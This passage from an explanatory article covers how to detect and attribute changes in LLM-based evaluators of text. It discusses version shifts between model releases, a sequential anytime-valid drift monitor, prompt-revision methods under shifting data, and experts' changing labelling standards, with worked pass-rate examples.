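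Scores for separate criteria can also look good while the system as a whole performs badly. Meta had used a panel of evaluators for over a year, and the checks on its individual parts looked acceptable. When auditors first compared the panel's overall results with independent labels, its Youden's J for detecting failures caused by the chatbot's own limitations was −0.022, no better than chance. It reached 0.55 after repeated audits and revisions, but Luo and Gao can't say which changes were responsible, because the guidelines, evaluators and reviewers all changed during that time.

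Netflix's explanations must pass several criteria, so Netflix also needs an overall check. It could use the weekly labels it already collects to estimate what share of the explanations subscribers saw were bad, if it weighted the texts by how often each kind occurs in production. That share would be a better measure of the service's quality than the evaluator's agreement with raters on any one criterion, but the paper doesn't report it.

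### Faults that people found by reading

The weekly reading turned up recurring faults that the agreement scores had not revealed. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently they made the comparison. Others compared two stand-up comedy specials that had similar catalogue tags but came from very different cultural settings. A third group met every required criterion but was still confusing or oddly worded.

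Agreement scores can miss faults like these because the evaluator and the raters work from the same guidelines, so both pass faults that no rule covers. When a fault recurs, the experts revise the guidelines, which changes the raters' instructions and the starting point for the evaluator's rubrics.

People who check explanations only by reading them may miss factual errors. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 14 models and 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations, and neither group reliably noticed false content. The participants were not trained raters with guidelines, so Netflix's panel may do better. But a rater who hasn't seen a film can easily accept a plausible but false claim about it, and if the evaluator accepts it too, the weekly check will count the evaluator's pass as correct. Netflix could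 have someone compare a few of the passed explanations with the titles' scripts or plot summaries each week.

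## Separating changes in the evaluator, the text and the experts' standard

If Netflix's weekly alert ever goes off, it will show that the evaluator's and the raters' judgments have diverged, but not why. A falling pass rate is even less informative, because the texts may have become worse, a new version of the evaluator may be stricter, or the experts may now expect something different. A company that misreads the cause may rewrite good texts or keep publishing bad ones.

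### New evaluator versions on the same texts

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how scores shift when only the evaluator changes. They gave the old and new versions of three open models the same prompt and the same machine-learning research proposals, from a fixed collection of 348. They repeated this with two pairs of commercial models. The table gives each shift in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread.

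| Change | Shift in average score | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | Moderate changes in ranking |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly by chance | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 93% of scores were the same number |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | 0.73 SD stricter | 33% of accept/reject verdicts changed |
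| DeepSeek V4 Flash → Pro | 0.42 SD more lenient | 17% of accept/reject verdicts changed |

The DeepSeek result comes from only 48 proposals. Even so, the five changes refute the common assumption that newer evaluators are always stricter.

An average can also hide what happened to individual texts. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third, so adding a constant to its scores would correct one group and make the other worse. Mistral Small 3.2's scores no longer distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones, although its lists of defects still did, and it still wrote a different rationale for each proposal. Rewording the rubric restored part of the spread in its scores, and the same model could still distinguish good code from faulty code. A company therefore has to test a new version with its own prompt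 and its own texts.

When the researchers used each version to pick the best 30% of proposals, the new version replaced 37% of the old version's picks for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this turnover is ordinary inconsistency, since 24–29% of Qwen's picks changed when the same version scored the proposals twice. In a follow-up analysis, the new version accounted for an estimated 12 percentage points of the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The totals behind these estimates don't match the main figures for Gemma and Mistral, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

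A new version of an evaluator may be better than the old one even if their scores are not comparable. Gemma 4's scores followed human reviewers' ratings more closely (a rank correlation of 0.59) than the other five open models' scores did (0.29–0.35). But improvement is not guaranteed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four test sets. None of the MiniMax updates clearly raised accuracy. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from the smallest to the next size did, and only on two of the test sets.

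### A test before switching versions

Zhang and Yang recommend a test of about 200 model calls before a new version goes into use. It needs a small set of texts that includes some known to be sound and some known to be flawed. The team then makes three checks in order:

1. If more than half of the scores are the same number, or the new version hardly separates sound texts from flawed ones, don't use it.
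2. If the ranking changed more than it does when one version scores the texts twice, re-score the old texts with the new version or keep the old version.
3. If only the general level moved, and more than 10% of pass/fail verdicts changed, calibrate the scores.

The order makes sense because calibration can't fix the first two problems. But when the researchers tried the procedure on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, they applied only the first and third checks. GPT-5.5's ranking differed from GPT-5.4's by more than repeated runs would explain, so the full procedure would have required re-scoring. They calibrated instead, which reduced the share of changed verdicts from 33% to 19%.

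In the GPT test, 12.5% of verdicts changed on the 48 test proposals, compared with 33% on the larger collection. A few dozen texts can be enough to detect that an evaluator has changed, but they are too few to estimate reliably how much its pass rate will change in production.

### Telling a changed evaluator from a worse product

Testing before a switch doesn't help if a provider changes a model without announcing it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a monitor for this. A cheap evaluator scores every new text, a stronger one scores a sample of them, and an alarm goes off if quality falls. After every five new texts, the strong evaluator also re-scores one text from a fixed set of 200 old texts with human labels. A second alarm goes off if the gap between the strong evaluator's scores and the human labels changes.

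Only a change in the evaluator can affect the second alarm, which uses a fixed set of old texts and labels. A stricter evaluator may set off both alarms, and the product alarm may go off first. After a product alarm, the team therefore waits for another 300 texts to pass. If the fixed-set alarm goes off by then, the team concludes that the evaluator changed. Otherwise, it concludes that the product became worse.

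The fixed-set alarm works like a series of bets that the evaluator has changed. The program starts with a total of 1 and updates it after each re-scored text:

new total = old total × [1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap)]

The gap is the evaluator's score minus the human score, rescaled from 0 to 1. The program sets the size of the bet, λ, using only earlier results. If the evaluator becomes stricter, the current gap falls below the usual one and the total tends to grow. A second total, with the sign reversed, grows if the evaluator becomes more lenient. At 10% growth per re-scored text, a total would reach the alarm level of 100 after 49 re-scored texts, by which time about 245 new texts would have come through.

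If the evaluator hasn't changed, the expected total stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five criteria and two directions, there are ten totals, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

The method is anytime-valid, meaning that it limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. A team can therefore check the results daily and act on any of them without raising that chance. A team that instead runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every day risks a false alarm each time, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days would be 79%. The anytime-valid limit doesn't mean that 90% of alarms are right, since that also depends on how often evaluators really change.

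### How quickly the monitor detects a change

Li tested the monitor on chatbot answers and on summaries of Reddit posts, in streams of 1,200 texts with a change after the 300th. In one test, Li replaced the strong evaluator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave scores at most 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, Li kept the same model but made its prompt stricter, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23. The table shows how often the monitor correctly attributed the change to the evaluator and the median number of texts it needed.

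| Change | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model, slightly more lenient | 58 of 60 runs, 498 texts | 50 of 60 runs, 555 texts |
| Stricter prompt | 110 of 120 runs, 370 texts | 120 of 120 runs, 205 texts |

Li counts 60 detections in the first cell, but two of those alarms seem to have gone off before the change. When nothing changed, the fixed-set alarm went off in 3% of runs. An ordinary test repeated after every observation gave false alarms in 75% of runs on chatbot answers and 67% on summaries.

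A service that monitors 100 texts a day would need about five days to notice the new model. It would also have to wait three days after a product alarm before attributing the alarm to the product. The whole system costs about 64% as much as running the strong evaluator on every text.

Using a smaller fixed set is risky. With 50 old texts and one re-score after every 20 new ones, the monitor detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs. When a simulated change made the evaluator much stricter, the monitor using this smaller set wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

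The monitor can miss two kinds of change. In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also become worse, but the rule still counts "the evaluator changed" as the correct verdict. A team that gets this verdict therefore still has to check its texts. The monitor also treats the human labels as permanently correct, so the fixed-set alarm doesn't go off if the experts' standard changes but the evaluator doesn't.

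### When the texts change and the evaluator stays the same

A new mix of texts can also lower an evaluator's agreement with people, as with the dose questions. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, created this situation with conversations from online shopping. People had rated them from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Each test was a stream of 500 chatbot turns, and after the 214th the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-rated turns.

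The evaluator was either GPT-5.4-nano or a version of Gemma 4. Its model never changed, but a program revised its prompt at six points, including turns 163, 265 and 417. The researchers compared several ways to revise it:

- **New rubrics.** A stronger model writes 12 rubrics, and the program keeps the best if it beats the current one.
- **GEPA.** A model examines the evaluator's mistakes and rewrites the prompt, while the program keeps several candidates that do well on different texts.
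- **SIMBA.** The program adds rules or scored examples drawn from earlier judgments.
- **Example selection.** The program searches for the most useful set of scored examples to include.

The next table shows the average distance between the evaluator's score and the human score for one of the three kinds of stream. The figures in brackets compare this error with the error under the original prompt.

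| Evaluator and method | Before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, new rubrics | 0.37 (58% lower) | 0.66 (12% higher) | 0.52 (25% lower) |
| GPT, GEPA then examples | 0.41 (51% lower) | 0.49 (21% lower) | 0.51 (27% lower) |
| GPT, SIMBA then new rubrics | 0.37 (58% lower) | 0.61 (7% lower) | 0.46 (34% lower) |
| Gemma, new rubrics | 0.34 (59% lower) | 1.04 (11% higher) | 0.59 (39% lower) |
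| Gemma, SIMBA | 0.35 (59% lower) | 0.58 (31% lower) | 0.47 (51% lower) |
| Gemma, examples | 0.56 (40% lower) | 0.53 (40% lower) | 0.54 (32% lower) |

By the end, every method did better than the original prompt, but most had not regained their earlier advantage. No method was best for both evaluators.

For GPT, the percentages also imply that the original prompt's error fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.6 when the mix of texts changed, while the error under the revised prompts rose. The new texts were therefore not simply harder, and much of the lost agreement came from the earlier revisions, which seem to have fitted the prompt too closely to the old mix. A company that revises its evaluator's prompt should keep running the original on a sample of texts, so that it notices if the revised prompt starts to do worse.

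On another kind of stream, the revision at turn 265 raised GPT's error with new rubrics from 1.10 to 1.33, more than twice the original prompt's error. The error fell to 0.44 after the last revision. The program's choice of data may explain the increase. It drafted the revision from the latest texts, half of which came from before the change, and chose among the candidates using still older texts, all from before the change. Testing candidates on the newest texts would be an obvious improvement.

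New rubrics were among the methods that used the fewest tokens. SIMBA's best version for Gemma used about 18.7 million tokens on a stream of 500 turns, or about 37,000 per turn, and a larger version used 26.3 million and did no better. Revising the prompt whenever recent errors became too large worked better than a fixed schedule in most settings. With the most sensitive trigger, the error with new rubrics was 0.47 instead of 0.53, but the prompt was revised more often.

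These figures leave out the largest cost, which is expert labour. The program received a correct human score immediately after every turn, and a company with enough experts to do that would hardly need an evaluator. If experts labelled only a few texts a day, both the trigger and the revision would come much later.

### When the experts' standard changes

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced EvalGen, calls a change in the experts' standard "criteria drift". Nine practitioners in the study were asked to build checks for a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing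 more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns.

The participants' early grades reflected a rule they no longer held. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't consider bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. An evaluator tuned on such labels would learn the abandoned rule.

The study covers people working out a standard in a single session of about an hour, so it doesn't show how a settled standard changes over months. It also doesn't report how many grades would have changed. Experts do revise their criteria in real projects, though. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts made their criteria more descriptive during a review, and disagreed with some of the evaluator's scores when they compared them with a chatbot's answers.

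A later experiment measured whether experts repeat their own judgments. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both without telling them. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. Individuals were more clearly inconsistent. The reliability of their repeated scores was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect, and one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had really changed.

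The ratings therefore don't fully support the paper's title. People's ratings wavered, but there is little evidence that their shared standard changed, and they gave qualities such as originality and clarity about the same relative weight throughout.

Between the rounds, the team also tuned an evaluator on the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch. After the team subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16. That correction uses only one idea per person, and its margin of error includes a real gain of 0.29. Still, without the repeated idea, the team would have credited the whole rise to its evaluator.

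### Why old labels may need relabelling

A label records an expert's decision under the rubric in use at the time. Suppose a phone company used to accept replies that sent customers to the billing FAQ, but its experts now fail them for tone. The reference set still contains such replies labeled as passes. On those replies, an evaluator that correctly applies the new rule will appear less accurate than one that follows the old rule.

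The company should relabel every text that the new rule could affect, along with a random sample of the others in case the experts' judgment has changed in ways nobody wrote down. It should keep the old labels, marked with the rubric version, because they are the only record of the earlier standard. Luo and Gao treat the reference set at Meta similarly. A disagreement with the evaluator can lead to a corrected label, a revised guideline or a better evaluator, and the evaluator's error rates need measuring again after any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines, the prompt or the model.

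One expert's reversal on one text is a weak reason to relabel anything, given how inconsistent the 63 researchers were. If the experts' standard has changed, several experts should shift their judgments in the same direction across many texts.

### A pass rate that falls from 92% to 86%

Suppose the phone company's evaluator passed 92% of replies in October. In November, the company installed a new version, which passed 86% of that month's replies. The company kept a random sample of 500 October replies, with the old version's verdicts and the labels experts gave at the time. The experts passed 93% of the sample.

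The company re-scores these 500 replies with the new version. It also mixes them with 500 random November replies and has its experts judge all 1,000 without seeing the dates, the old labels or the evaluator's verdicts. The table shows the pass rates that would point to each cause.

| Cause | New version, October replies | Experts now, October replies | Experts now, November replies |
|---|---|---|---|
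| The new version is too strict | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| The replies became worse | 92% | 93% | 87% |
| The standard rose, and the new version follows it | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| A mixture | 88% | 91% | 89% |

If the new version still passes 92% of the October replies, as it would if the replies had become worse, the change of version can't explain the drop. If it passes only 86% of them, the change of version explains the drop, but the company needs the experts' new labels to tell whether the new version is too strict. If the experts still pass 93% of the October replies, the company should correct the new scores or return to the old version. If they now pass 87%, the new version is probably right, and the company should relabel its reference set and re-score the October replies before it compares the two months.

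In the mixture, the new version accounts for four of the six lost points, since its pass rate on the October replies is 88% instead of 92%. Worse replies account for the other two. The experts' pass rate on the October replies has also fallen by two points, so about half of the evaluator's extra strictness matches their new standard, but only if the experts and the new version fail the same additional replies. The company has to check this reply by reply.

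The experts can also raise their standard without changing the evaluator's pass rate. If the company hadn't updated the evaluator, its pass rate would have stayed at 92% while the experts' fell to 87%, and only the fresh labels would have shown the difference.

Sample size limits what the company can conclude. If the new version fails 40 of the October replies that the old one passed, and passes 10 that the old one failed, the drop is 6 points with a margin of ±2.7. The experts' comparison of October with November is less precise because the two months have different replies. With 500 replies from each month, a 6-point difference has a margin of ±3.7. With 200, the margin is ±5.9, so a 6-point difference is barely large enough to rule out chance. To detect the 2-point decline in the mixture, the experts would need to judge more than 1,700 replies from each month.

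If the old version is still available, the company can also run it on all the November replies. A pass rate of 90% instead of 92% would suggest the same 2-point decline at much lower cost, unless the November replies contain a new kind of fault that the old version misses.
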